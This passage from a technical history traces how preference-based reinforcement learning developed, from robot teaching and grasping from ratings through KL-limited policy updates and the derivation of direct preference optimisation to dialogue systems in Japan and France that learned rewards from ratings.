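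There is much less evidence from human teachers. Akrour and colleagues state in *Interactive Robot Education* that they taught the e-puck themselves, but they do not say who judged the Nao, which they trained five times for each figure. They report on their poster that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that people outside the team also taught a robot at some point, but they give no number of teachers and no error rate. They concluded that a person could teach a robot simple behaviour in minutes. That seems fair for the Nao, but nobody had yet shown that someone outside the team could do it.

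Every version also modelled utility as a weighted sum of features. Such a sum cannot represent a teacher who wants a robot to go fast only when nobody is nearby, unless somebody adds "fast with nobody nearby" as a separate feature. It also gives the tenth minute at the goal the same value as the first. With a few dozen features and a simple goal, these limits hardly matter, and the weighted sum lets the program learn from very few answers. More flexible models can represent more complicated preferences but need more data.

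None of the experiments used a swarm. The closest was the simulated pair of robots in 2011, while the e-puck and the Nao each learned alone. The approach therefore remained mostly untested in the setting that had made rewards and demonstrations impractical, where many robots share a goal.

The researchers also planned to work on identifying which part of a run the teacher had disliked. They imagined a robot that could ask "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?" Wilson's team had a simpler solution, which was to use short clips. These leave less doubt about what the teacher disliked, but someone has to know which moments are worth showing.

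### Where the people and the ideas went

The Orsay group had close ties to the researchers in the previous sections. The record of Akrour's LRI thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, lists Johannes Fürnkranz of Darmstadt as one of the two reviewers. The examiners included Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, from the Bordeaux group that had worked on unlabelled feedback, and Viappiani, whose criterion APRIL had borrowed. Ideas could easily have travelled between the European groups through these ties. There was also one documented route to Japan, as researchers from Orsay and Kyushu University wrote *Direct Value Learning* (2012), a workshop paper on another preference-based approach to reinforcement learning.

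The 2017 team acknowledged that its algorithm followed the same basic approach as the Orsay papers of 2012 and 2014, making this the clearest line of descent from European robotics to RLHF.

In his 2024 talk, Akrour said that current methods using large neural networks need more than 500 judgements, orders of magnitude more than older methods that actively chose their questions. He considered this unrealistic for most users. The tasks are also harder, so worse questions do not explain the whole difference. Akrour added that most research still relied on simulated users, and that little was known about how closely they resembled real ones.

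He has since returned to the problem in a 2023 project funded by the ANR, the French public research agency, which he coordinates at Inria in Lille. The aim is to learn farm management from human feedback alone, without help from a reinforcement-learning expert. Farmers have to weigh yield against water and fertiliser use, and each may strike a different balance, so the project cannot simply pool hundreds of answers from different people as though they came from one person.

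## Grasping from ratings, and the limit on how far a policy may move

Teachers of the Orsay robots usually just chose between two runs. A second group at Darmstadt, around the roboticist Jan Peters, thought that a teacher could tell a robot more. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot hand that needed as few as six numerical ratings to learn to pick up a box. Its learning algorithm limited how far each new policy could move from the previous one. The algorithm's central formula is also the starting point of direct preference optimisation, and a related limit has been part of training language models on human feedback since 2019.

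### Why the grasping team chose ratings

Researchers had proposed many formulas for a stable grasp, but people who guided a robot's arm by hand got better results. Demonstrations would not suit every skill, though, since few people could throw a basketball with a robot's arm.

Daniel and colleagues accepted that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them, but thought the one bit each comparison provides was too little. They cited a 1956 review in which the psychologist George Miller concluded that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about something that varies in one respect, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. A rating also lets the teacher express a strong preference, such as by giving −900 to a grasp that drops the box and 300 to one that only tilts it.

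The teacher in the grasping experiment could choose any rating from −1,000 to 1,000 but, judging by Miller's figures, could probably not reliably distinguish more than about 15 levels. The team therefore treated each rating as a measurement with an error and had the program estimate the size of that error.

Researchers at OpenAI later chose comparisons instead of ratings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that people had found it hard to give texts consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks. This is compatible with the grasping result, because a grasp has an obvious scale from dropped to secure, while a text can be good or bad in many ways.

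### A reward model with a margin of error

The robot had no camera image or description of the object. It calculated the force at each fingertip from its joint torques, and the team assumed that these forces were enough for the reward model to predict a rating.

The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that grasps with similar forces deserve similar ratings:

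similarity = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the difference in forces between two grasps and ℓ is a distance that the program estimates from the data. If the teacher has rated only one grasp, with a rating of R, the prediction for another grasp is

predicted rating = R × similarity × s² / (s² + n²),

and the uncertainty is the square root of

s² − similarity² × s⁴ / (s² + n²).

Here s is the expected spread of ratings before the teacher has given any, and n is the typical size of the teacher's error. Suppose s is 500, n is 100, and the teacher gives the first grasp a rating of 800.

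| Difference in forces from the rated grasp | Predicted rating | Uncertainty | Uncertainty divided by the teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 769 | 98 | 1.0 |
| Half of ℓ | 679 | 251 | 2.5 |
| ℓ | 467 | 402 | 4.0 |
| Three times ℓ | 9 | 500 | 5.0 |

The prediction is slightly below 800 even for an identical grasp, because some of that rating may have been error. The rating is almost no help in predicting the reward for a very different grasp, so the prediction there is nearly zero and the uncertainty returns to its starting value.

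### When the robot asked

The hand tried 15 grasps at a time. After each batch, the program decided whether it needed the teacher.

1. It nominates the grasp that has the best chance of beating the highest-rated one so far.
2. If the teacher has already rated that grasp, the program stops asking and goes on to improve the policy.
3. Otherwise, it divides its uncertainty about the grasp by the teacher's typical error. If the result is above a threshold, the robot repeats the grasp, the teacher rates it, and the program returns to step 1. If not, it stops asking.

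The threshold for the real hand was 3. If the program nominated one of the last two grasps in the table, the robot would ask the teacher to rate it. It would not ask about the second grasp in the table, because its prediction there is already fairly good compared with the teacher's precision.

A higher threshold means fewer questions but risks poor learning. On a simulated arm with five joints, raising it from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and reduced performance moderately. Performance was clearly getting worse by 2, so choosing a threshold of 3 for the real hand gave priority to asking few questions.

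The model supplied the rewards for all the other grasps. The Orsay robots queried a person in every round, but the hand could go through a whole batch without a query.

### A box, a broken thumb and a pestle

The hand had five fingers and 15 joints. It had to lift a small cardboard box and keep it in its original orientation. The researchers had filled the box with metal bars so that a weak grasp would drop it. The robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials.

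The robot learned a successful grasp in every trial. The first trial took six ratings and the second took twelve. In the third, a joint in the thumb broke after about 80 grasps, and the robot could no longer produce the grasps that had earned high ratings, so it switched to a different way of holding the box. Nobody had programmed it to detect a broken thumb, but the fingertip forces in the new grasp were unlike any the teacher had rated, so the model's uncertainty rose and the robot asked for many more ratings, for a total of 27.

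For comparison, the team wrote a reward by hand, based on a target for the total force across the fingers. The robot learned to pick up the box reliably in two of the three trials, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts, but it did not keep the box in the right orientation. The researchers called this reward naive, so the result does not show that ratings would beat a reward that an expert had spent weeks on.

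They then gave the robot a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and narrower at one end, and reused the six ratings from the first trial without adding any. The hand needed different joint positions to hold the pestle, but similar fingertip forces still indicated a secure grasp, and the robot learned to pick it up reliably. This is a practical advantage of learning a reward model separately from the policy, since the old ratings still applied even though the old policy would have put the fingers in the wrong places. This was only one trial with an object of roughly similar size, and it worked because the team had chosen to describe grasps by their forces.

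The team also compared ratings with demonstrations in a simulation. A robot arm had to pass through one or two given points, with a best possible score of about 1,000. With one point, five ratings led to a score of 995 and five imperfect demonstrations to 983. With two points, five demonstrations led to 994 and five ratings to 971, but ten ratings did slightly better than ten demonstrations.

The main reservation is that the researchers rated the real robot's behaviour themselves, as Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues state in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, a longer account from 2015. They knew what the program needed and had a stake in rating consistently. They left tests with non-experts for later. Two EU projects, CompLACS and 3rd Hand, supported the work, and 3rd Hand had also supported the Bordeaux research on unlabelled feedback.

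### Asking only if the answer could change the policy

The first rule for asking questions was designed to improve the reward model, but a better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. On the simulated arm, the program kept asking questions after the policy had stopped improving.

To decide whether to ask the teacher to rate a candidate, the 2015 version estimates how much the rating would change the policy. It computes one update for a rating somewhat higher than predicted and another for a rating somewhat lower, then measures how far each resulting policy would be from the one it would reach without asking. If the average distance is large enough, it asks for the rating.

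Like the Orsay group's criterion, this rule gives no credit for information that would make no difference to the robot's behaviour. On a simulated pendulum, it needed fewer than half as many ratings as the old rule. A real robot arm then learned to swing a pendulum upright in all three trials with about eight ratings each. (The 2017 experiment used a simpler rule, asking about clips on which several reward models disagreed.)

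To measure the distance between the two policies, the program used the KL divergence. The same measure controlled how the robot learned.

### Why each update had a limit

The robot's learning algorithm came from *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010), by Peters, Mülling and Altün, who were then at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. They wanted to stop a learner from discarding what it knows. If a robot tries ten grasps and one from the left works, it could switch entirely to grasping from the left. But that success may have been luck, and the robot won't discover this if it stops trying other grasps.

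Earlier methods avoided this by taking small steps. Peters and colleagues credited Kakade (2002) and Bagnell and Schneider (2003) with the insight that a step's size should be measured by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, not its parameters. They made this an explicit limit. Each update maximises expected reward while keeping the KL divergence from the observed behaviour at or below ε, which the designer chooses. The limit covers both the actions the robot takes and the situations it gets into.

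Daniel and colleagues had another reason to want such a limit, since their reward model was accurate only for grasps similar to those the teacher had rated. The policy changed gradually, so the earlier ratings remained informative. A jump to a completely different kind of grasp would have made them nearly useless, as in the last row of the table above.

Limiting how far a policy may move does not guarantee a good result. In simulated table tennis, a program had to choose between prepared strokes, such as forehands and smashes. When it started from a policy that returned about 24% of balls, it sometimes settled too early, at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%.

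### From the limit to a formula

The best policy within the limit has a simple form. To keep the derivation short, consider a single situation in which the robot chooses one action and receives a reward. Let q(a) be the probability that the old policy chooses action a, p(a) the probability under the new policy, and r(a) the reward. The program has to maximise

Σ p(a) r(a), subject to Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)) ≤ ε and Σ p(a) = 1.

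The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence. The standard technique for such problems puts a price on each constraint. With a price of η on divergence and λ on the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, the program maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − η Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)) − λ Σ p(a).

At the maximum, a small change in any p(a) makes no difference, so the derivative for each action is zero:

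r(a) − η ln(p(a) / q(a)) − η − λ = 0.

Only the first two terms differ between actions. Solving for p(a) therefore gives

p(a) = q(a) exp(r(a) / η) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one, with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

The parameter η is usually called the temperature. Suppose the old policy chooses equally often among three actions with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. They add up to 11.11, so the new probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. The table gives rounded figures for this and other temperatures.

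| Temperature | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL divergence from the old policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 0.01 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 0.66 | 1.85 |

The designer sets ε, and the program finds the temperature. Setting ε to 0.27 gives the row for a temperature of 1. Even the action with the lowest estimated reward keeps some probability, so the robot can still try it and discover that the estimate was too low.

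In a task with many steps, an action may be valuable because of the situation it leads to. The full algorithm therefore replaces r(a) with the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one.

### Running the formula backwards

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows the old and new policies can recover the rewards, up to a constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

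r(a) = η ln(p(a) / q(a)) + η ln Z.

In the example at a temperature of 1, the logarithms of the three ratios are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. They rise in steps of 1, as the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 do. Each is lower than its reward by the missing constant, ln Z, which is 1.31.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this reversal. In standard RLHF, reinforcement learning raises the score from a reward model while a penalty keeps the language model close to a reference policy. The best possible result of this training follows the same formula, with whole answers in place of actions, the reference policy in place of q, and the penalty strength β in place of η.

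For three actions, calculating Z takes a few seconds. For text, Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers just 20 fragments long.

The Bradley–Terry model gets around this problem because it uses only the difference between two scores. Two answers to the same question have the same Z, so it cancels out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) / π_ref(B))))).

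Here π is the language model in training and π_ref is the reference policy. Everything on the right is easy to calculate. The program adjusts the language model directly to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. It makes the largest corrections where the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The logarithms of these two ratios, 2 and ½, differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the formula implies an 80% chance that a person prefers A. If β is 0.1, it implies only 53%, and the probabilities would have to change much more to reach 80%.

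This method still has a reward, but only as the ratio between two language models' probabilities. Developers therefore cannot reuse the judgements for a new kind of model as easily as the Darmstadt team reused its six ratings for the pestle.

### What direct preference optimisation took from robotics

Rafailov and colleagues cite four papers for the formula itself. The oldest, by Peters and Stefan Schaal in 2007, is about reward-weighted regression, a control method in which a robot imitates its own past actions and gives more weight to those that earned more reward. The second, from 2019, develops the same idea, and the other two are about language models.

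The paper's note on author contributions also documents this inheritance, crediting co-author Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. The robotics method was therefore part of the team's thinking early on.

Neither the 2010 paper with the explicit limit nor *Active Reward Learning* is in the reference list. Peters worked on both and on the cited 2007 paper, and the methods are closely related. In 2010, Peters and colleagues wrote that their algorithm and reward-weighted regression led to very similar updates for tasks made up of separate attempts, but that they did not yet fully understand the connection.

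Direct preference optimisation took less from research on learning from human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues cite several such papers as background, including one on correcting a robot arm's movements, one on teaching a robot to hand objects to people, and one by Busa-Fekete and colleagues on the racing method. They list all three among methods that generally estimate a scoring function first, although the racing method does not. They do not cite the Orsay group or preference-based policy iteration, which is further evidence that the idea of skipping the reward model reappeared independently.

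### Rewards from behaviour before and after learning

In Japan, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had already used the reversed formula to work out what people and animals were trying to achieve. Their patent, *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, stems from an August 2014 application. Uchibe worked at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and at ATR, the institute that developed the robot that adapted to body signals.

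Their method compares two sets of behaviour, such as an expert's and a beginner's. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, gives the central equation as

(1/β) ln(π(y|x) / b(y|x)) = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x).

The left side compares how often the expert and the baseline move from situation x to situation y. On the right, q(x) is the immediate reward, V is the value of a situation, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. If the expert makes a move more often than the baseline does, that move probably leads to a valuable situation.

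Uchibe trained a classifier to guess whether a given move came from the expert or the baseline, because it would be difficult to estimate both probabilities separately and then divide them. Suppose the two sets of data are the same size and the expert makes a certain move three times as often as the baseline. A good classifier will then give a 75% probability that the move came from the expert. That is odds of three to one, which is the ratio used in the equation.

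Slides for a Japanese talk by Uchibe, *確率推論による順・逆強化学習* ("Forward and inverse reinforcement learning through probabilistic inference"), describe applications of the method to both animals and people. In one experiment, a rat learned to press the correct lever when it heard a tone. The rat's behaviour before learning served as the baseline, and its behaviour afterwards served as the "expert" behaviour. In another experiment, seven people learned to balance a long and a short pole. According to the patent, the rewards the method estimated from their movements could predict their performance in new trials.

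For the 2017 paper, three people played six Atari games, producing 1.5 million frames of data. The estimated values gave a reinforcement-learning program a head start, and it learned faster than from the game's score alone. The patent also describes inferring from a person's clicks which news articles they would like to read next, which is similar to what modern recommendation systems do.

The rat experiment closely resembles direct preference optimisation, in which the implied reward is also a comparison of behaviour before and after learning. But Uchibe and Doya had both behaviours and inferred the reward from them, while Rafailov and colleagues used a reference policy and people's comparisons to find the new policy. Uchibe and Doya also had to separate immediate rewards from later ones, whereas direct preference optimisation gives each complete answer a single score. The Japanese experiments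 used no human judgements, so the method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues do not cite this work, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. However, the patent relies on methods for estimating ratios by Masashi Sugiyama, Takafumi Kanamori and others in Japan. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) cites the same methods to estimate the ratio between the answers people chose and those of a reference policy. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model* (2024) trains a classifier for a similar purpose, as Uchibe did. Japanese work on statistics therefore probably reached language-model alignment without passing through Uchibe and Doya's experiments. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science and the development agency NEDO supported Uchibe's research with public funds.

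### Where the penalty in text training came from

The KL penalty was already in use on language models four years before direct preference optimisation. When Ziegler and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on human comparisons, they did not use the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the model's text and ρ is the model before this training. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. They also stated the exponential formula for the best possible policy, without citing anyone for it, and used it to check how close their training had come to the optimum on a test task.

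For the penalty, they credited Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Jaques's 2017 paper, *Sequence Tutor*, describes a network that first learned to compose melodies from existing music and was then trained with rewards based on music theory, while a penalty kept it close to what it had learned. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used related methods to learn from people's unintended reactions in conversations with a chatbot. Rafailov and colleagues also credit Jaques for the objective they solve.

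The subtitle of the 2017 paper calls its technique KL control. The technique came from research on controlling physical systems by Bert Kappen in the Netherlands, Emanuel Todorov in the United States, and Konrad Rawlik, Marc Toussaint and Sethu Vijayakumar in Britain and Germany. It starts from how a system behaves when nobody steers it, such as a pendulum hanging down. The method penalises the controller for changing that behaviour, and the KL divergence measures the penalty. Jaques's team used the original music network as the uncontrolled system, and Ziegler's team used GPT-2.

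In their patent, Uchibe and Doya also name Kappen's and Todorov's work as their framework. The patent's method and the penalty in text training therefore share a source, but neither came from the other.

The 2010 limit from Tübingen also reached text training by a separate route. Ziegler and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update close to the previous policy. John Schulman and colleagues developed PPO, and they had discussed the 2010 algorithm in their 2015 paper on its predecessor. Their methods constrain updates differently and do not use the exponential formula, so PPO shares only the general idea of a limited step with the Tübingen work.

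### From the last policy to a fixed one

Training with PPO and a KL penalty therefore limits the policy in two ways. PPO's own limit works like the robot's, because it keeps each new policy close to the one before the update. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training.

The difference is easy to miss because the formula is the same. In the example with three actions, suppose the program repeats the update several times at a temperature of 1.

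| Update | Probabilities if the anchor is the last policy | Probabilities if the anchor is the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9%, 24%, 67% | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Second | 2%, 12%, 87% | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Fifth | 0%, 1%, 99% | 9%, 24%, 67% |

If the anchor moves, the limit controls only how fast the policy changes, and after enough updates the policy can end up anywhere. A fixed anchor makes the limit apply to the policy's total change. More training then brings the policy closer to the best compromise between reward and divergence, but not beyond it.

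Each choice suited its task. The robot hand began with a random policy, so a penalty for moving away from it would have kept the robot grasping badly. GPT-2 already wrote good English, and further training could easily damage that ability.

Both teams wanted to keep the policy where the reward model's predictions were accurate, but they did this differently. The robot could get another rating whenever it was in an unfamiliar situation, as it did after the thumb broke, so the region where its reward model was accurate moved with the policy. In the simplest version of text training, people judge only the original model's answers, and the reward model becomes less reliable the further the policy moves from them.

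It is also hard to say in advance how much movement to allow. The same β sometimes led to quite different amounts of divergence, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and had the program adjust β during training. The target for continuing a story in a cheerful tone was 10, which means a typical continuation became about 22,000 times as probable as under the original model. That is a factor of about 1.5 for each of the 24 word fragments, enough to change the tone while leaving most of the grammar intact.

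Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new judgements throughout training, which is closer to what the robot did, but they kept the original model as the anchor. In the style tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The fixed anchor therefore helped define the task, which the limit never did for the robot hand.

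## Dialogue systems that learned rewards from ratings before 2017

In 2010, nine years before OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human comparisons, researchers at the Japanese company NTT were calculating rewards from people's ratings of conversations. A group at the French company Orange and several French institutions published similar work from 2012. These systems learned when to speak, which tone to use, or whether to ask a question or show sympathy, but none learned to compose sentences.

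In the United States, Marilyn Walker and colleagues had already used a measure of user satisfaction as the reward for a spoken email assistant in 1998, according to *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012). The measure combined task completion with penalties for things such as the length of the conversation. Critics objected that neither theory nor experiment justified combining these in a weighted sum.

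### A quiz agent with discomfort buttons

NTT's quiz agent used almost the same learning procedure as the ATR robot that adapted to body signals. In *User-adaptive Coordination of Agent Communicative Behavior in Spoken Dialogue* (2010), Dohsaka, Kanemoto and colleagues had a robot quizmaster give hints about a famous person. In half of the sessions, a second robot joined as a fellow contestant. The program adjusted four settings: the pause before the robots spoke unprompted, the pause before they replied, how long they looked at someone, and the interval between hints.

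The main difference was that people gave the feedback deliberately. NTT gave its 32 users a controller and asked them to press one of three buttons whenever a pause or a look bothered them. The program added up the presses for each hint, adjusted for the hint's length, and counted the result as a negative reward. It updated the settings after every ten hints, or 15 times in a two-hour session. The team saw the buttons as a first step and hoped to detect discomfort from behaviour instead.

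By the end, users rated the robots' pauses and looks as more appropriate than at the start. Most settings also changed less in the last three updates than in the first three. However, the program made smaller updates when the worst discomfort in a round was low compared with the worst it had recorded, so the settings would have changed less over time even if people had simply grown tired of pressing buttons. The study had no comparison group with fixed settings, so some of the improvement may also reflect familiarity.

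### A listener that would not stop greeting

The next NTT system was meant to make people feel that somebody was listening to them. Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues (2010) collected 1,260 text chats between 37 speakers and ten listeners for *Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Annotators labelled each sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as greeting someone, asking about a habit or expressing sympathy.

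A woman who had not taken part then rated each chat from 1 to 7 for how well she would have felt heard as the speaker. The team used her ratings instead of the speakers' own because two people can mean different things by the same number. This made the ratings more consistent, but the system learned what one outsider thought would satisfy a speaker.

The program gave each act two rewards. The first was the predicted rating for a conversation in which the listener chose that act at that point. The second rewarded smoothness, and was larger when a human listener was more likely to choose the same act. The team trained the system on the 250 chats about food.

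The system produced only labels for acts, so 16 people turned its sequences of acts into imaginary conversations, which three judges rated out of 7. The same people and judges did this for five other ways of choosing acts.

| How the acts were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 6.07 |
| Copied from real chats | 5.22 |
| Trained on ratings and smoothness | 3.76 |
| At random | 2.67 |
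| Statistical model of the chats | 1.17 |
| Trained on smoothness alone | 1.16 |

The system trained on smoothness alone kept greeting the user, because in the data a greeting usually follows another greeting. Adding a reward learned from satisfaction ratings stopped the repetition. Greetings occur in both good and bad conversations, so they received only an average reward, and the system selected acts with higher rewards instead.

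The smoothness reward, like the KL penalty in later text training, was meant to keep a program close to human behaviour. But a program could earn it by choosing the most common act every time. A KL penalty would discourage this, because real listeners vary what they do.

The handwritten rules won by a wide margin, but the test probably favoured them. They produced simple sequences that were easy to turn into sentences, while real conversations are irregular and lost their wording when annotators reduced them to labels. That would explain how the rules could beat human listeners, but the trained system might still have lost to the rules in a fairer test.

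### From ratings to ranked pairs

Two members of that team, Meguro and Minami, then worked with Hiroaki Sugiyama on a method that uses only the order of the ratings. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, combined inverse reinforcement learning with pairwise comparisons. They explain in a Japanese version, *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), that a strict rater might give a conversation 3 and a lenient one 6, even if both would rank it in the same place. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids ratings, but it treats every recorded conversation as equally good.

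Sugiyama's doctoral thesis, *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (2016), describes the method in detail. It used 1,259 of the chats, now with ratings from two outsiders, and worked as follows.

1. The program turns one person's ratings into pairs, each with a better and a worse conversation. It ignores pairs whose ratings differ by less than two points, because small differences may be accidental.
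2. It sets up a reward for each possible change from one act by the speaker to the next, such as from a greeting to talking about a habit. With 32 acts, there are 1,024 of these rewards.
3. It calculates the value of each reply the listener could give, looking two steps ahead.
4. It adds up these values over a whole conversation to predict how good the conversation is.
5. If it has put a pair in the wrong order, it adjusts the rewards to raise the better conversation's total relative to the other's. It then returns to step 3.
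6. The finished policy always chooses the reply with the highest value.

In symbols, the value of reply a after the speaker's act s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, s′) + max over a′ of Σ P(s″ | s′, a′) × R(s′, s″)].

Here P is the probability of the speaker's next act, and R is the reward for the change. The first part covers the speaker's next act, and the second covers the one after that, assuming the listener makes the best choice in between.

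Suppose a woman says that she always cooks at home. If the agent asks a question, there is an 80% chance that she will say more about herself, but if it thanks her, the chance is only 30%. If the reward is 1 when she says more and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.8 for asking and 0.3 for thanking, leaving out the second step. The agent therefore asks the question.

The number 1 comes from the pairs. Suppose the program predicts a total of 4.1 for a conversation that the rater gave a 6, and 4.5 for one that she gave a 3. If the conversation she rated higher contains more of these personal replies, the program raises their reward. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the method does not calculate how likely a person is to prefer one conversation. Once a pair is in the right order, it no longer affects the rewards.

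Rating each conversation once also takes much less work than comparing every pair. Sugiyama gave this as an advantage over the German preference-based policy iteration, which needs comparisons between individual actions. But the pairs derived from the ratings are not independent, so one careless rating can put hundreds of them in the wrong order.

Human listeners seldom ruin a conversation completely, so Sugiyama added 200 random sequences of acts to the training data and gave them the lowest rating. In the main experiment, these and 500 real conversations produced 149,515 training pairs. A separate set of 300 real conversations produced 18,177 pairs. At that rate, about two thirds of the pairs in the main experiment must have matched a real conversation with a random sequence. Much of the training therefore taught the program to tell human conversations from random sequences, which required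 no human ratings.

### How closely the program matched a second rater

Sugiyama trained the program on one person's ratings and checked how well its predictions matched the other person's. He also ran a test on the conversations whose two ratings were within a point of each other. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Source of the predictions | All conversations | Conversations with similar ratings |
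|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 0.200 | 0.363 |
| Ratings used directly as rewards | 0.069 | 0.218 |
| Imitating highly rated conversations | −0.001 | 0.285 |
| The other human rater | 0.211 | 0.817 |

Ranking worked better than either alternative. In the first column, the program also appears almost as good as a person, and Sugiyama suggested that it might stand in for human evaluators. But the two people put pairs in the same order only 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and sometimes gave the same conversation a 2 and a 6. Where their ratings were similar, the program did far worse than a person.

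The more cautious conclusion is that the order of the ratings contains useful information that their raw values obscure. Sugiyama left testing the policy in conversation with people for later work.

### Scores for phone calls in France

The French group kept the ratings as numbers. Its first system let Orange customers book a technician by phone when their landline failed. At eight points in a call, a program chose whether the voice should sound neutral, calm or dynamic. Inverse reinforcement learning was unsuitable because no expert can demonstrate which tone is best. Callers could only say afterwards how well the call had gone.

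El Asri and colleagues had 740 calls with ratings between −1 and 1. They tried two algorithms for dividing each rating among the moments of the call so that a program could learn faster. One estimated how promising each stage of a call was and rewarded progress to a better stage. The other chose rewards whose total was as close as possible to the caller's rating.

On 200 calls not used in training, the totals differed from the ratings by an average of 0.31 and 0.29. Some of the largest errors occurred because the system could detect that a caller had booked an appointment, but not whether it was the one the caller wanted, so it gave high scores to calls that had ended with the wrong booking.

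The team did not train a policy with these rewards, but suggested that preserving the order of the ratings might matter more than matching their values. The NTT researchers preserved the order in their work the same year.

### The regression

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the second algorithm further. They assumed that a person's score for a dialogue is a discounted sum of hidden rewards plus some error:

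score = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … + error,

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive situations and γ makes later ones count for less. Each reward is a weighted sum of the situation's features, r(s) = θ · φ(s). The program chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (score of dialogue i − θ · μᵢ)²,

where μᵢ is the discounted sum of the features in dialogue i. This is ordinary least-squares regression, the method used to fit a straight line to points on a graph.

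Suppose there are only two situations, one in which the system has understood the caller and one in which it hasn't, and γ is 0.9. If a call with two understood turns gets a score of 7.6, the reward for an understood turn must be 4, because 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. If a call with one understood turn followed by a misunderstood one gets 3.1, the reward for a misunderstood turn must be −1, because 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = 3.1. With hundreds of calls, no set of rewards will fit every score exactly, so the regression finds the closest fit.

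The team proved that, if raters score a dialogue by adding up its rewards, the squared error of the estimated rewards roughly halves each time the number of scored dialogues doubles. This is a strong assumption, because it fails for anyone who judges a call mainly by its worst moment or by how it ended.

In experiments on randomly generated problems, the new method learned from 500 scored trajectories. Two standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms could match it only if their demonstrations were optimal in about 80% and 55% of situations, respectively. Scoring may therefore be unnecessary when good demonstrations are available, but it is more useful when the recorded behaviour is poor, as it often is in the logs of a working phone system.

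The team argued that scoring also takes less effort than comparing every pair, and that preference-based methods learn a policy rather than a reward. The second claim fits the German algorithm better than the 2011 Orsay paper they cited for it, whose method did learn a utility.

### Shorter calls, less convenient appointments

The dialogue experiment used 1,734 conversations in which people negotiated an appointment with a computer and then rated it from 1 to 10. The team built a model that predicted these ratings from conversation length, speech recognition quality and task completion. The model then scored up to 1,500 simulated conversations, and the regression turned those scores into rewards. A policy trained on the rewards could accept a time, propose another, repeat what it had understood and continue, or ask for confirmation.

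The best learned policy scored 8.45 on predicted satisfaction, compared with 8.27 for a simple handwritten policy. It also shortened the average conversation from 6.5 turns to 4.8. But the value of the appointments, on a measure that combined the user's preferences with the system's, fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

El Asri and colleagues considered a shorter call with a less convenient appointment a better compromise. But they used the same model of predicted satisfaction to score the policy in training and to grade the result, and nobody used the new policy in a real call. The experiment shows that the method can find behaviour that the model scores highly, but not whether people would want that compromise.

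### A few acts instead of free text

Orange's first program chose among three tones, the appointment system among four acts, and the NTT listener among 32 acts. GPT-2 chooses each word fragment of its answer from about 50,000.

The short menus of acts made it possible to learn from hundreds of ratings, but they limited what the rewards could represent. The NTT reward treated all questions about habits alike, whether friendly or rude, and could not penalise a false statement. But a program with 32 acts has few ways to exploit its reward, whereas a language model can search an enormous range of wordings for one that a reward model overrates.

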